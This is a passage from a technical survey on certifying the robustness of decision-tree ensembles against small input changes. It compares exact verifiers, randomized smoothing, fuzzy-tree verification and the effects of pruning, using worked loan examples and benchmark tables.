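| Diabetes | 20 | 0.86 | 0.06 s | 0.02 s | 3.4 |
| Spam web pages | 100 | 0.66 | 47 s | 0.4 s | 117 |
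| Forest cover types | 80 | 0.79 | 355 s | 3.4 s | 105 |
| Handwritten digits | 200 | 1.00 | 367 s | 5.1 s | 71 |
| Digits 2 and 6 only | 1,000 | 0.81 | 23 s | 0.6 s | 39 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 300 | 0.79 | 68 min | 1.3 s | 3,163 |

Across all nine data sets, the guaranteed radius was between 0.66 and 1.00 times the exact radius. The number of trees does not reliably predict the exact solver's running time. The solver took far longer on 300 trees for the physics data than on 1,000 trees for the digits, probably because the physics trees have more tests per attribute. They are up to eight levels deep and share 28 attributes, which allows about 2,700 tests per attribute. The shallower digit trees have about 19 tests per pixel, so a small change in a pixel crosses few thresholds.

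Training affected the radius more than the choice of verifier did. On all ten handwritten digits, the average exact radius was 0.011 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.264 for one of the same size trained for robustness. The 78% verified accuracy at radius 0.2 mentioned earlier came from a robustly trained 200-tree model. Checking each image took 12.6 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes using the MILP solver.

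### Splitting the input space: VoTE and Silva

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built the tool VoTE to search through combinations of paths. It follows a path down the first tree to a leaf, continues into the second tree with the resulting box, and backtracks as soon as the box becomes empty. In the two-tree example, it finds three possible combinations and discards the fourth. The search is complete if it runs to the end, but it may have to visit every combination that the permitted changes allow.

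When a test cuts a box in two, VoTE visits the smaller part first because it is more likely to lead to an empty box soon. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that this made verification of random forests 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast as always going left first or always going right first. Their main test used models that use six attributes to predict whether two vehicles will collide. For a forest of 25 trees up to 20 levels deep, checking 3,000 test cases against changes of 0.05 took 42 minutes. When they retrained the forest on data with added noise, the same check took almost 15 hours, because the new trees had fewer short branches and therefore many more combinations of paths.

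Deeper trees were also less robust. In forests of 25 trees, raising the maximum depth from 10 to 20 increased accuracy from 90.0% to 94.5% but reduced the share of robust cases from 50.3% to 29.6%.

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents Silva, which is designed to avoid listing every combination. Like TreeCert, it uses abstract interpretation, but it represents sets of inputs as boxes instead of systems of inequalities. For a given box, Silva finds the reachable leaves in each tree and computes a range for each class's score. It rules out a class if that class's highest possible score is below another class's lowest. For example, if four classes have the ranges 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4, only the first and third can have the highest score.

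Silva is done with a box if the original answer is the only one possible there. If the original answer is impossible, every input in the box is a counterexample. Otherwise, Silva cuts the box along the leaves of the next tree and checks the pieces. In the two-tree example, it starts with x from 4 to 6, where the sum could be anywhere from −4 to +2, and cuts at the first tree's threshold, 5.5. Above 5.5, the sum is −1. At or below 5.5, the first tree scores −2 and the second at most +1, so the sum is at most −1. Since the sum is negative in both pieces, Silva can certify the prediction without cutting at the second tree's threshold.

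After the last tree, no piece remains undecided, so Silva is complete as long as boxes describe both the tests and the permitted changes exactly. Boxes exactly describe tests on single attributes and changes limited by L-infinity distance. If the limit is on the sum of all changes, the smallest box around the permitted region also contains inputs outside the limit, so Silva could raise false alarms. Trees whose tests combine several attributes would need other shapes.

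Ranzato and Zanella compared the two tools on the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel's brightness to change by one step on a scale from 0 to 255. The times cover the whole test set:

| Ensemble | Silva | VoTE |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees, depth 10 | 20 s | 11 s |
| Forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 4,353 s | 7,704 s |
| Forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 8,289 s, with 0.4% margin | more than 7 hours |
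| Boosted, 75 trees, depth 10 | 6 s | 116 s |
| Boosted, 100 trees, depth 10 | 147 s | 974 s |
| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 9,459 s, with 0.4% margin | more than 7 hours |

In the rows with a margin, Silva reached its 60-second limit on some images, so the share of robust images could be up to 0.4 percentage points higher or lower. Increasing the forest from 25 to 50 trees made Silva about 200 times slower. The permitted changes to each image were also very small, and larger changes make more leaves reachable.

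The measure used to choose splits also affected robustness. With 25 trees of depth 25, the forest trained with entropy kept the same prediction under all such changes for 39.4% of the images, compared with 31.8% for the forest trained with Gini impurity, although both had an accuracy of about 96%.

It is less clear whether boosted trees are easier to verify than forests. Boosted trees were easier in both tests on VoTE. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* came to the same conclusion in 2025, but notes that its models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the type of ensemble may not explain the difference in time. Ranzato and Zanella found the reverse on measurements of electric motors, where a boosted ensemble of 30 trees with depth 7 took almost 7 hours to verify and a forest of 35 trees with depth 20 took about 24 minutes. They suggest that part of the reason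 may be CatBoost, a boosting library that uses the same test across a whole level of a tree, which keeps more leaves reachable.

### Searching the best combinations first: Veritas

Chen and colleagues' multi-level method can stop at only a few points. When it merges trees in pairs, an ensemble of 200 trees allows only eight rounds, each much harder than the last. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) note in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* that the method often stalls after a few rounds and that much of the merging does not improve the bound. Their tool, Veritas, takes much smaller steps and always continues with the most promising combination of leaves.

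Veritas builds up combinations one leaf at a time. For each partial combination it computes

f = (scores of the leaves chosen so far) + (best score still reachable in each remaining tree)

A partial combination can never lead to a total above its f, so the highest f on the list is an upper bound on the ensemble's score. Veritas repeatedly takes the combination with the highest f and extends it with each compatible leaf of another tree. This is A*, a standard search method from route planning.

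In the two-tree example, f starts at +2. If Veritas chooses the first tree's +1 leaf, x must be above 5.5, so the second tree can score only −2 and f falls to −1. If it chooses the −2 leaf, the second tree can still score +1, so f also falls to −1. After one step, no combination of leaves can reach a positive score, so the prediction is safe.

Given enough time and memory, Veritas finds the exact maximum, so it is complete in principle. It can also produce an example of a flip when it stops early, whereas the multi-level method must finish first. Veritas gives less weight to the second part of f, so it reaches full combinations sooner. Each full combination corresponds to real inputs and therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum, in addition to the upper bound. For a prediction of no, a negative upper bound proves robustness, and a positive lower bound comes with an input that flips the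 prediction. If zero lies between the bounds, robustness remains undecided.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the multi-level method on handwritten digits, using 50 boosted trees of depth 5 for each digit. In 1,260 searches, Veritas guaranteed a larger radius in 15.5% and the same radius in the rest. For 99% of its results, it also proved that no larger radius was possible. In 59% of the bound calculations, Veritas reached the multi-level method's best bound more than 1,000 times faster.

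The experiments also included tasks that were not restricted to the area around one input, such as finding the highest possible output when only some attributes were constrained. Far more leaves are reachable in these tasks than near a known input. The ensembles had 25 to 500 trees, and each task had a time limit of 30 seconds. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as the multi-level method. The gap between Veritas's lower and upper bounds was at most half of the upper bound in more than 95% of the tasks on three of the four data sets, but in only 69% on the physics data.

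Such tasks can reveal odd behaviour anywhere in a model. One ensemble predicted a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. Veritas searched for the words that would raise the prediction most. For a video with the words "live", "breaking", "news" and "war", it found that adding "big" and "trailers" raised the prediction about a hundredfold.

### More than two classes

Most of these methods work with a single sum whose sign decides the answer. When there are more than two classes, such as granting a loan, rejecting it or referring it to an officer, the methods can compare two classes at a time by subtracting one class's score from the other's. These comparisons are enough for ordinary robustness, because a rejection is robust exactly when neither of the other two classes can overtake it.

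Comparing classes in pairs is not enough to determine whether a change can lead to one particular class. Devos and colleagues (2024) give an example with a forest whose leaves count examples of three classes. One input has the counts 15, 6 and 18, and another nearby has 16, 20 and 8. The first class beats the second on one input and the third on the other, so both pairwise checks succeed, even though this forest has no input where the first class beats both others at once.

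Solving the pairs separately therefore cannot produce a false certificate, but it can leave open a question that a better method would settle. This happened in 7% to 30% of cases in tests on six real data sets. The researchers extended Veritas to consider all the classes at once. The average query took about a second or less on their models, which they had kept small enough to avoid running out of time. For boosted trees, the extended version was usually much slower than the pairwise method because it must search the trees of every class instead of two.

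### What tools reached in 2025 and 2026

The time needed to verify ordinary ensembles exactly still varies widely. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* measured times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds with a MILP-based verifier. The data set accounted for much of the difference, and the time grew exponentially with model size. In 2026, Varshney and colleagues still described Veritas as the state of the art for robustness.

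Their own tool, SViM, addresses sensitivity, which involves two unknown inputs instead of changes to a known one. They started with the encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues, but it was slower than an existing tool that used only yes-or-no variables. After they adapted the encoding to the problem, SViM was about ten times faster than earlier methods. It can handle up to 800 trees of depth 8, or about 200,000 leaves, and was the first such tool to support more than two classes. They tested it on 36 ensembles trained on 18 data sets. Its scale shows how much solvers have improved since 2015, but not how long computing an exact radius would take for the same models.

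A narrower question can be much faster to answer. *CERBO* (2026) certifies recourse, meaning changes a rejected person could make to get a different decision. Its certifier takes a median of 0.6 to 1.9 milliseconds per person, while an exact program takes 0.9 to 4.1 seconds. The certifier also accepts ensembles of up to 1,000 trees from XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosting library. Even the exact program might be fast enough for a bank, since at 4.1 seconds each it could check 1,000 applicants in a little over an hour.

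These tools verify an ensemble without changing how it is trained. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) takes another approach, training the ensemble to be easy to verify.

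## Certificates from averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the search through combinations of leaves by certifying a different classifier, built from a trained base model. This smoothed classifier adds random noise to copies of an applicant's attributes and returns the base model's most common answer on those copies. If the base model rejects nearly all of them, the smoothed classifier must also reject a slightly different applicant, because most of that applicant's noisy copies are the same.

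### From an average to a radius

Take the applicant with income 3 and savings 2, and add noise of up to 4 in either direction to each attribute, with every value equally likely. The noisy copies fill a square with sides of 8. Incomes run from −1 to 7 (the tests also work outside the 0 to 10 scale), and three quarters of them are at most 5. Savings run from −2 to 6, so they never exceed 6, and five eighths of them are at most 3. The loan tree rejects a share

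p = 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 0.625 = 0.906

of the copies. If the applicant's income changes by 1, the square slides sideways and loses an eighth of its area. At worst, the tree rejected everything in the strip that the square loses and grants everything in the strip that it gains, so p falls by at most an eighth. It can fall by 0.406 before it reaches one half, which takes a total change of 0.406 · 8 = 3.25. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) give the general formula in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. For uniform noise between −λ and λ, the certified radius is

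R = 2λ(p − ½)

in L1 distance, the sum of the changes to all attributes.

Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, gives a radius in L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. If the base model has a single straight cut at distance c from the input, then p = Φ(c/σ) and the formula returns c. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the smoothed prediction cannot change at a smaller distance for any other base model with the same p. With σ = 2, the loan tree rejects 93.2% of this applicant's noisy copies, so R = 2 · 1.49 = 2.98.

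Both formulas need p to be above one half. With three or more classes, the Gaussian radius can also use the runner-up's probability q:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify a prediction even when p is below one half. If the base model grants 45% of the copies and refers 30% to an officer, the radius is 0.2σ.

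Smoothing is much weaker for L-infinity distance. Lee and colleagues' formula for uniform noise and d attributes is

R = 2λ − 2λ(1.5 − p)^(1/d)

which gives the applicant a radius of 1.84. With 30 attributes and the same p, it would be 0.14. An L2 radius also implies an L-infinity radius, but one has to divide it by √d, which is 28 for an image of 784 pixels.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the tree. For this applicant, the tree has an L2 radius of only √(2² + 1²) = 2.24, less than the certified 2.98. Both radii can be correct because the two classifiers can disagree. For example, the tree grants a loan to an applicant with income 5.5 and savings 3.5, who is 2.92 away, but it rejects 60% of the noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier rejects the loan. A bank that relies on the certificate therefore has to make its decisions with the smoothed classifier. Even for that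 classifier, 2.98 is only a lower bound, because the formula allows for the worst base model with the same p. The true distance to the smoothed classifier's border is about 3.20.

### Why the average usually comes from sampling

Computing p exactly for a neural network takes too much computation to be practical, so the usual procedure draws noisy copies of the input, counts the network's answers, and uses a lower confidence limit in place of p. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies per image, and certifying 50,000 images took more than 1,500 hours of GPU time.

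Such a certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, typically 99.9%, and the procedure abstains when the count is too close. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all n copies get the same answer, the 99.9% lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/n). The largest Gaussian radius is therefore 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000.

None of this is necessary for the loan tree, because its leaf boxes make p a short sum of products, but calculating p for an ensemble takes more care.

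### Exact averages for one-split trees

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) computes p exactly for ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. The loan tree is equivalent to an ensemble of three stumps that each cast one vote for a loan: one if income is above 5, one if savings are above 3 and one if savings are above 6. Approval takes at least two votes. Savings above 6 therefore always bring approval, savings above 3 and up to 6 bring approval only if income is above 5, and savings of 3 or less always bring rejection, as in the tree.

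The two savings stumps see the same noisy value, so their votes are not independent. If savings exceed 6, they also exceed 3. Horváth and colleagues therefore group the stumps by attribute and work out the distribution of each group's total. For the applicant with income 3 and savings 2, with σ = 2, the groups have these distributions:

| Votes from the group | Income group | Savings group |
|---|---|---|
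| 0 | 0.841 | 0.691 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.286 |
| 2 | – | 0.023 |

The noise on income is independent of the noise on savings, so the probabilities multiply. A total of 0 has probability 0.841 · 0.691 = 0.582. A total of 1 can occur in two ways, with combined probability 0.841 · 0.286 + 0.159 · 0.691 = 0.350. The ensemble rejects in both cases, so p = 0.932, the same as for the tree.

With many attributes, the number of combinations grows exponentially, but many of them have the same total. Dynamic programming, which builds up a solution from stored partial results, adds one group at a time and keeps only the probability of each total t:

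P_i(t) = Σ_j P_{i−1}(t − s_ij) · q_ij

Here q_ij is the probability that noisy attribute i falls in its j-th interval, and s_ij is the group's score there. To keep the number of possible totals small, Horváth and colleagues round every leaf score to a grid, typically of 100 steps. For 500 stumps, that leaves about 50,000 possible totals. Rounding does not weaken the proof, because the rounded model makes the predictions. Certifying an ensemble of more than 500 stumps on about 2,000 images of handwritten digits took 1.2 seconds.

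On one pair of digits, the average certified radius was 33% larger with the exact method than with 100,000 samples per image, because the exact method's radius is not limited by the number of samples.

### Independence that the certifier chooses

Multiplying 0.841 by 0.691 requires independent events, and these are independent because the probabilities describe the noise, which the certifier draws separately for each attribute. The applicant's own income and savings stay fixed throughout the calculation, and the radius covers every input within that distance, however common or rare. The certificate therefore holds however the attributes are correlated among real applicants, who tend to save more when they earn more.

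The chance that real measurement errors leave the decision unchanged may differ from 0.932, because naturally occurring noise may be correlated. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) covers naturally occurring noise.

### Training for the noise

A model trained without noise can do very badly under smoothing. Horváth and colleagues choose each threshold by entropy, but they count every training example partly on the left and partly on the right, according to where its noisy copies would fall. On a breast-cancer data set with σ = 1, this gave a verified accuracy of 86.1% at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 75.2% for training on randomly drawn noisy examples and 25.5% for training on clean data. The model trained on clean data had a smoothed accuracy of only 26.3% even without an attack.

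Training for uniform noise can produce base models that are useless without it. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* describes stumps trained on handwritten digits whose thresholds were all below −1 or above 1.9, although pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. Without noise, every image falls on the same side of every threshold, so the base model gives every image the same output. Images can be distinguished only by how often their noisy copies cross the thresholds. With noise between −2 and 2, for example, a white pixel (brightness 1) exceeds a threshold of 2.5 an eighth of the time, and a black pixel (brightness 0) never does.

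The table compares verified accuracy in L2 distance with an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, which bounds the worst case for unsmoothed stumps. The boosted version adds stumps, or ensembles of them, to handle training examples that the current model cannot certify.

| Data set | Radius | Earlier method | Smoothed stumps | Smoothed and boosted | Boosted, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
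| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 60.6% | 75.2% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Images of shoes | 0.4 | 51.5% | 81.2% | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.8 | 63.4% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 96.3% |

The gains are large, but they don't measure how much tighter the proofs have become, because the two methods certify different classifiers. Smoothing also lowers accuracy. A conventionally trained model classified 95.0% of the shoe images correctly, four percentage points more than the boosted one.

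### Numerical and categorical attributes together

Numerical noise can't meaningfully be added to a category such as "self-employed", so Horváth and colleagues leave categorical attributes free of noise and compute their worst case directly. For each attribute, they calculate how far a change of category could push the score towards the wrong answer. To cover an attacker who can change up to k of these attributes, they add up the k largest effects and shift the whole distribution of scores by that amount.

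Suppose the loan ensemble also gives one vote to employees and none to the self-employed, and still needs two votes. The applicant is self-employed. If the applicant claims to be an employee, the bank rejects only when the other stumps give no votes, which has probability 0.582. The radius is then 2 · Φ⁻¹(0.582) = 0.41. This joint certificate guarantees that, even with a false employment status, the applicant cannot get a loan by changing income and savings within an L2 distance of 0.41.

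Horváth and colleagues tested joint certificates on credit-risk data with 7 numerical and 13 categorical attributes. They scaled each numerical attribute to a standard deviation of 1. The figures are balanced, meaning they average the verified accuracies of the two classes, so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%.

| Attributes used | Categories changed | L2 radius 0 | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1.0 |
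|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical only | – | 56.1% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| Both kinds | 0 | 74.1% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| Both kinds | 1 | 52.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |
| Both kinds | 2 | 29.3% | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Both kinds | 3 | 13.6% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Categorical attributes make the model much less dependent on the numerical ones, but a single false category is enough to bring it close to the level of a model that always gives the same answer. The figures also depend on which cases are in the test set. The 74.1% result averaged only 65.3% over five different splits of the data.

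### Why deeper trees break the grouping

The method extends to deeper trees only if no two of them share an attribute, so it always works for a single tree. A tree that tests both income and savings belongs to two groups. If a second tree tests income and age, noise on income affects both trees, so their scores are no longer independent. One could put both trees in a single group covering all three attributes, but the number of boxes in that group multiplies with each tree added. In an ordinary forest, most trees share attributes, so all the trees soon end up in one group.

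Lee and colleagues had already used this fact in 2019, for single trees over yes-or-no attributes that test each attribute at most once. Their noise flips attributes at random, and the distance is the number of attributes an attacker changes. Because they know the whole tree, they can compute the exact worst case instead of allowing for every possible base model. On molecular data, the exact method's guaranteed probability for the correct class was on average 0.36 higher than the general bound when one attribute changed, and 0.40 higher when two did.

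Good's thesis *Trustworthy Learning using Uncertain Interpretation of Data* (2024) proves that computing the smoothed prediction is NP-hard for tree ensembles in general. The clause trees of Kantchelian and colleagues show why, because Gaussian noise produces every combination of true and false with some probability, so the ensemble has a positive score on some noisy copies exactly when all the clauses can be true at once.

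Sampling still works for such ensembles. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to XGBoost and LightGBM models that detect attacks on computer networks. The paper warns that abstentions dominate when models are trained without noise, but even without it, an XGBoost model reached a verified accuracy of 74% on one data set and a LightGBM model reached 80% on another. It leaves rigorous certificates for mixtures of continuous and discrete attributes to future work. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) certifies tree ensembles without sampling, but it measures distance by paths through the trees, so its radii cannot be converted into a permitted change in income.

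### Kernel density trees

Good motivates smoothing by treating recorded data as uncertain. A kernel density tree replaces each training value with a small spread of values, called a kernel, which may be uniform or Gaussian. With a uniform kernel of half-width 0.5, an applicant's income of 4.9 is spread evenly from 4.4 to 5.4. A test at 5 then sends 60% of that applicant left and 40% right, and the learning algorithm uses these fractional counts to choose splits.

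A new applicant can also follow several branches at once, which makes the tree a fuzzy tree. With a Gaussian kernel of σ = 2, the applicant with income 3 and savings 2 belongs 82.2% to the lower left leaf of the loan tree, 11.0% to the lower right, 4.9% to the upper right and 1.9% to the upper left. The two rejecting leaves add up to 93.2%, the same p as before, so the same radius formulas apply. Good writes them as bounds on how far p can fall when the input moves by a distance r:

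Gaussian kernel, L2: p(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − r/σ)

uniform kernel, L1: p(x + δ) ≥ p(x) − r/(2λ)

The bounds also hold if leaves contain probabilities instead of firm answers, but the radius shrinks. If the rejecting leaves gave rejection a probability of 0.8 and the granting leaves gave it 0.2, the average would be 0.759 and the radius 1.41 instead of 2.98. Good therefore recommends replacing each leaf's probabilities with its most likely class after training. A third bound uses the slope of p at the input. The worst case for the Gaussian formula is a single straight cut, which makes p as steep as it can be, so a gentler slope rules that case out. For the applicant, this bound raises the radius only from 2.98 to 3.01.

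For a forest, the simplest approach averages the trees' smoothed predictions and puts the result into the radius formula. The certificate is sound, but its radius can be far smaller than the true one. In Good's extreme example, n trees always give one answer and n + 1 always give the other. The majority never changes, so the true radius is infinite, but the average is barely above one half. With 101 such trees, the formula certifies a radius of only 0.012σ.

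Good's remedy is to bound each tree first, average the bounds, and search for the largest distance at which this average stays above one half. If three trees give the correct class 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30, averaging first certifies 0.71σ, while bounding first certifies 1.67σ. Bounding first rarely helps with uniform kernels, because their bound is a straight line. It can never certify a forest as more robust than its most robust tree, even when the trees' weaknesses lie in different directions.

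Good compared the verified accuracies of an ordinary tree, a kernel density tree, a forest of kernel density trees and Horváth and colleagues' stumps:

| Data set | Distance and radius | Ordinary tree | Kernel tree | Kernel forest | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | L1, 1.0 | 0.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | L1, 1.0 | 0.0% | 94.1% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | L2, 0.25 | 1.2% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 93.9% |
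| Digits 2 and 6 | L2, 0.5 | 0.6% | 91.1% | 79.5% | 91.7% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | L2, 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 84.9% |

The kernel trees do well at small radii but very poorly at larger L2 radii. Good thinks the likely cause is the training algorithm, which only handles kernels made of flat steps and so cuts off the tails of the bell curve. The comparison also somewhat favors the kernel trees, because it uses the stump results without boosting.

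Good also reports average certified radii, a measure that *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticises. Horváth and colleagues' experiments include an example of the problem. On breast-cancer data, rounding leaf scores too coarsely produced a model that seems to have given every patient the same answer. This model had an accuracy of 65% and an average radius of 20.7, while a useful model had an accuracy of 93% and an average radius of 0.65.

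### Verifying fuzzy trees

Smoothing formulas give a lower bound on the radius and apply only to trees whose fuzziness comes from a suitable kernel. Good also developed the first algorithm for verifying fuzzy trees more generally. Methods for ordinary trees don't work on fuzzy trees because they rely on the score being constant within each leaf box, whereas a fuzzy tree's score can vary continuously.

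The algorithm first finds the smallest and largest weight w that each test can give its right branch within the permitted region. It then works upwards from the leaves. If U_left and U_right are upper bounds for the two branches, the upper bound at the node is the larger of the values that

(1 − w) · U_left + w · U_right

takes at the smallest and the largest w. Lower bounds work the same way.

Suppose that the root of the loan tree shifts weight gradually from left to right as income rises from 4 to 6, and that each savings test does the same from one point below its threshold to one point above. Granting leaves score 1 and rejecting leaves score 0. If the applicant with income 3 and savings 2 can change each attribute by up to 1.5, income reaches at most 4.5, so the right branch gets a weight of at most 0.25. Savings reach at most 3.5, so the score is at most 0.75 on the right and 0 on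 the left. The upper bound on the total score is therefore 0.25 · 0.75 ≈ 0.19, well below one half, so these changes cannot overturn the rejection.

The bound is often too loose because different tests reach their extreme weights at different inputs. The algorithm then splits the region in two at the test that contributes most to the gap between the bounds, and continues with the piece with the highest upper bound. Good proves that this reaches any chosen precision in finitely many steps.

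However, there may be a great many steps. Verifying even one fuzzy tree is NP-complete, whereas an ordinary tree can be verified in a single pass. This is partly because a fuzzy tree multiplies the weights along each path, so its score can rise and fall in complicated curves.

Good tested the algorithm on ten data sets with trees of 13 to 305 nodes, searching for the smallest L-infinity change that flips a prediction. For trees with smooth S-shaped tests, 987 of 1,000 searches finished within an hour, and the mean time per data set ranged from 5 seconds to more than 6 minutes. For trees whose weights change along a straight line, as in the example, 994 searches finished. The SMT solver Z3 finished only 181 of these, and it cannot handle the S-shaped tests.

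Good also checked whether any two similar inputs, anywhere in the input space, could receive very different scores. This doubles the number of unknowns, and on the largest tree 12 of the 16 checks ran out of time.

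## What pruning by information gain does to a certificate

A decision tree is usually pruned before a bank uses it, because a smaller tree is easier to read and often makes fewer mistakes on new applicants. Pruning moves the border between approval and rejection, so it changes the exact radius of many predictions, which can grow or shrink.

### Stopping early and cutting back

The simplest pruning rule sets a minimum information gain. Pre-pruning applies it while the tree grows. If no split at a node reaches the minimum, the node becomes a leaf and predicts the majority class. Post-pruning grows the full tree first, then works up from the bottom, turning a split into a leaf when both children are leaves and the gain is below the minimum.

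Here are 40 training cases that fit the loan tree:

| Income | Savings | Rejected | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 | up to 6 | 16 | 2 |
| up to 5 | above 6 | 0 | 2 |
| above 5 | up to 3 | 2 | 0 |
| above 5 | above 3 | 2 | 16 |

The root has 20 cases of each class, so its entropy is 1 bit. The income test splits them into two halves, each with 16 cases of one class and 4 of the other. Each half has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the test gains 0.278 bits. In the low-income half, the savings test separates 18 cases with an entropy of 0.503 from 2 with an entropy of zero. The weighted average entropy is 0.453, so the gain is 0.269. The high-income half is a mirror image with the same gain.

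A minimum of 0.27 keeps the root and removes both savings tests, whether the bank applies it before or after growth. The pruned tree rejects everyone with an income of up to 5 and grants all other loans. It is right on 32 of the 40 cases, compared with 36 for the full tree. (Software differs here. scikit-learn multiplies each gain by the share of cases that reach the node, so the savings tests would score only 0.134.)

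On other data, pre-pruning and post-pruning give different trees. Suppose a bank grants loans only when exactly one of the two attributes is high, and there are ten training cases for each combination. Splitting on either attribute at the root gains no information, so pre-pruning stops there with a single leaf. Each lower split gains a full bit, so post-pruning keeps the whole tree. Buntine (2013), in *Decision Tree Induction Systems*, an analysis first written in the 1980s, gives an extreme case in which seven bits of an eight-bit word reveal nothing about whether the number of ones is even. Small gains alone are therefore not a safe reason to stop growing a tree. In the loan example, the single-leaf tree has an infinite exact radius for every applicant but is wrong half the time, so a larger radius after pruning does not always mean a better tree.

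Buntine also explains why cutting back can help at all. In this Bayesian account, the probability of a rule given the data satisfies

log P(rule | data) = log P(rule) − n · error + constant

where n is the number of cases and the error measures how far the rule's class proportions are from those in the data. Candidates for the next split differ in only one test, so the first term is about the same for all of them, and the split with the highest gain wins. A pruned tree never fits the training data better than the full one, so only the first term can favour it. Pruning thus rests on a prior belief that simple rules are likelier, or that similar cases tend to belong to the same class. In the loan tree, the upper left leaf contains just two cases, and a bank that removes it is betting that those two approvals were exceptions.

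### Opposite effects on two applicants

In the full tree, the exact radius was 0.1 for applicant A (income 3, savings 5.9) and 2 for applicant B (income 4.9, savings 1). The pruned tree still rejects both. Each now needs an income above 5 to get a loan, so A's radius rises to 2 and B's falls to 0.1.

When pruning turns a subtree into a leaf, every input in its region gets the same answer. For an applicant who already had that answer, some boxes with the opposite answer disappear and no new ones appear, so the radius stays the same or grows. For an applicant outside the region who has the opposite answer, the radius stays the same or shrinks. Removing the savings test for low incomes changes the upper left box from approval to rejection, which increases A's radius and does not affect B's. Removing the test for high incomes changes the lower right box from rejection to approval, which reduces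 B's radius to almost zero and does not affect A's.

The two tests have the same gain, so pruning by a minimum gain can't remove one and keep the other. Information gain doesn't depend on how far the cases are from a threshold or on where A and B are.

Summary figures can hide such changes. An attacker who can change one attribute by up to 1 can flip the full tree's answer in 24% of the square and the pruned tree's in 20%, but 12% of the square is unstable only after pruning. Pruning looks even better on the bank's four test applicants. The pruned tree corrects the one mistake, on the applicant with income 4 and savings 7, so verified accuracy at radius 0.5 rises from 75% to 100%. At radius 1.5 it stays at 50%.

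Certificates for the whole model can also fail after pruning. The full tree approved every applicant with savings above 6, but the pruned tree rejects an applicant with income 3 and savings 9, so the bank must verify the pruned tree from scratch. For an ensemble, this can take hours unless pruning has also left the trees' thresholds far apart.

### Scoring a split after an adversary has moved the cases

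Gain can take distance into account if one computes it for the worst case. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, largely the same group that built the multi-level verifier, let an imaginary adversary move every training case by up to ε in each attribute before scoring a split. The robust score of a split on attribute j at threshold η is

RS(j, η) = min S(j, η, moved cases)

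where S is the ordinary gain and the minimum covers all permitted moves. The algorithm picks the split with the highest robust score.

Only cases within ε of the threshold can change sides, but m such cases allow up to 2^m arrangements. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about which moves hurt. Let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of cases of each class at the node, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers that go left. If

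(n₀ + 1) / N₀ ≤ n₁ / N₁

then moving one case of class 0 from right to left lowers the gain. The same holds with the classes swapped. The proof treats n₀ as continuous and shows that the slope of the gain has the same sign as n₀/N₀ − n₁/N₁. The adversary should therefore bring the two proportions together, since a split that sends the same share of both classes left gains nothing. The algorithm looks for the moves that make the proportions as nearly equal as possible. This takes O(dn²) time per split for n cases and d attributes.

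To apply this to the loan tree, the 40 cases need positions:

- Among low incomes, the two granted applicants above the savings threshold have 6.2 and 6.4. One rejected applicant has 5.8, and everyone else has less than 5.5.
- Among high incomes, nobody has savings between 2 and 4.
- Nobody has an income between 4 and 6.

With ε = 0.5, no case can cross the income threshold or the savings threshold for high incomes, so those tests keep their gains of 0.278 and 0.269. In the low-income half, 2 of the 4 granted applicants and all 16 rejected ones are on the left. Moving one granted applicant left raises the share of granted applicants there to 3/4, which is closer to the rejected applicants' share of 1, so the gain falls to 0.124. Moving the other makes the two shares equal and lowers the gain to zero.

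A minimum robust gain of 0.2 therefore removes only the savings test for low incomes. In the resulting tree, A and B both have a radius of 2. If the training cases had instead crowded around the threshold of the savings test for high incomes, the same rule would have removed that test and left both applicants with a radius of 0.1. A robust score describes the training cases near a threshold and is not a certificate for a new applicant.

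For boosted trees, even O(dn²) is too slow. Chen and colleagues try only four arrangements of the cases near the threshold: leave them, move them all left, move them all right, or swap the two sides. They take the lowest of the four scores, although another arrangement could score lower. The score, taken from XGBoost, subtracts a constant γ, which acts as a minimum gain.

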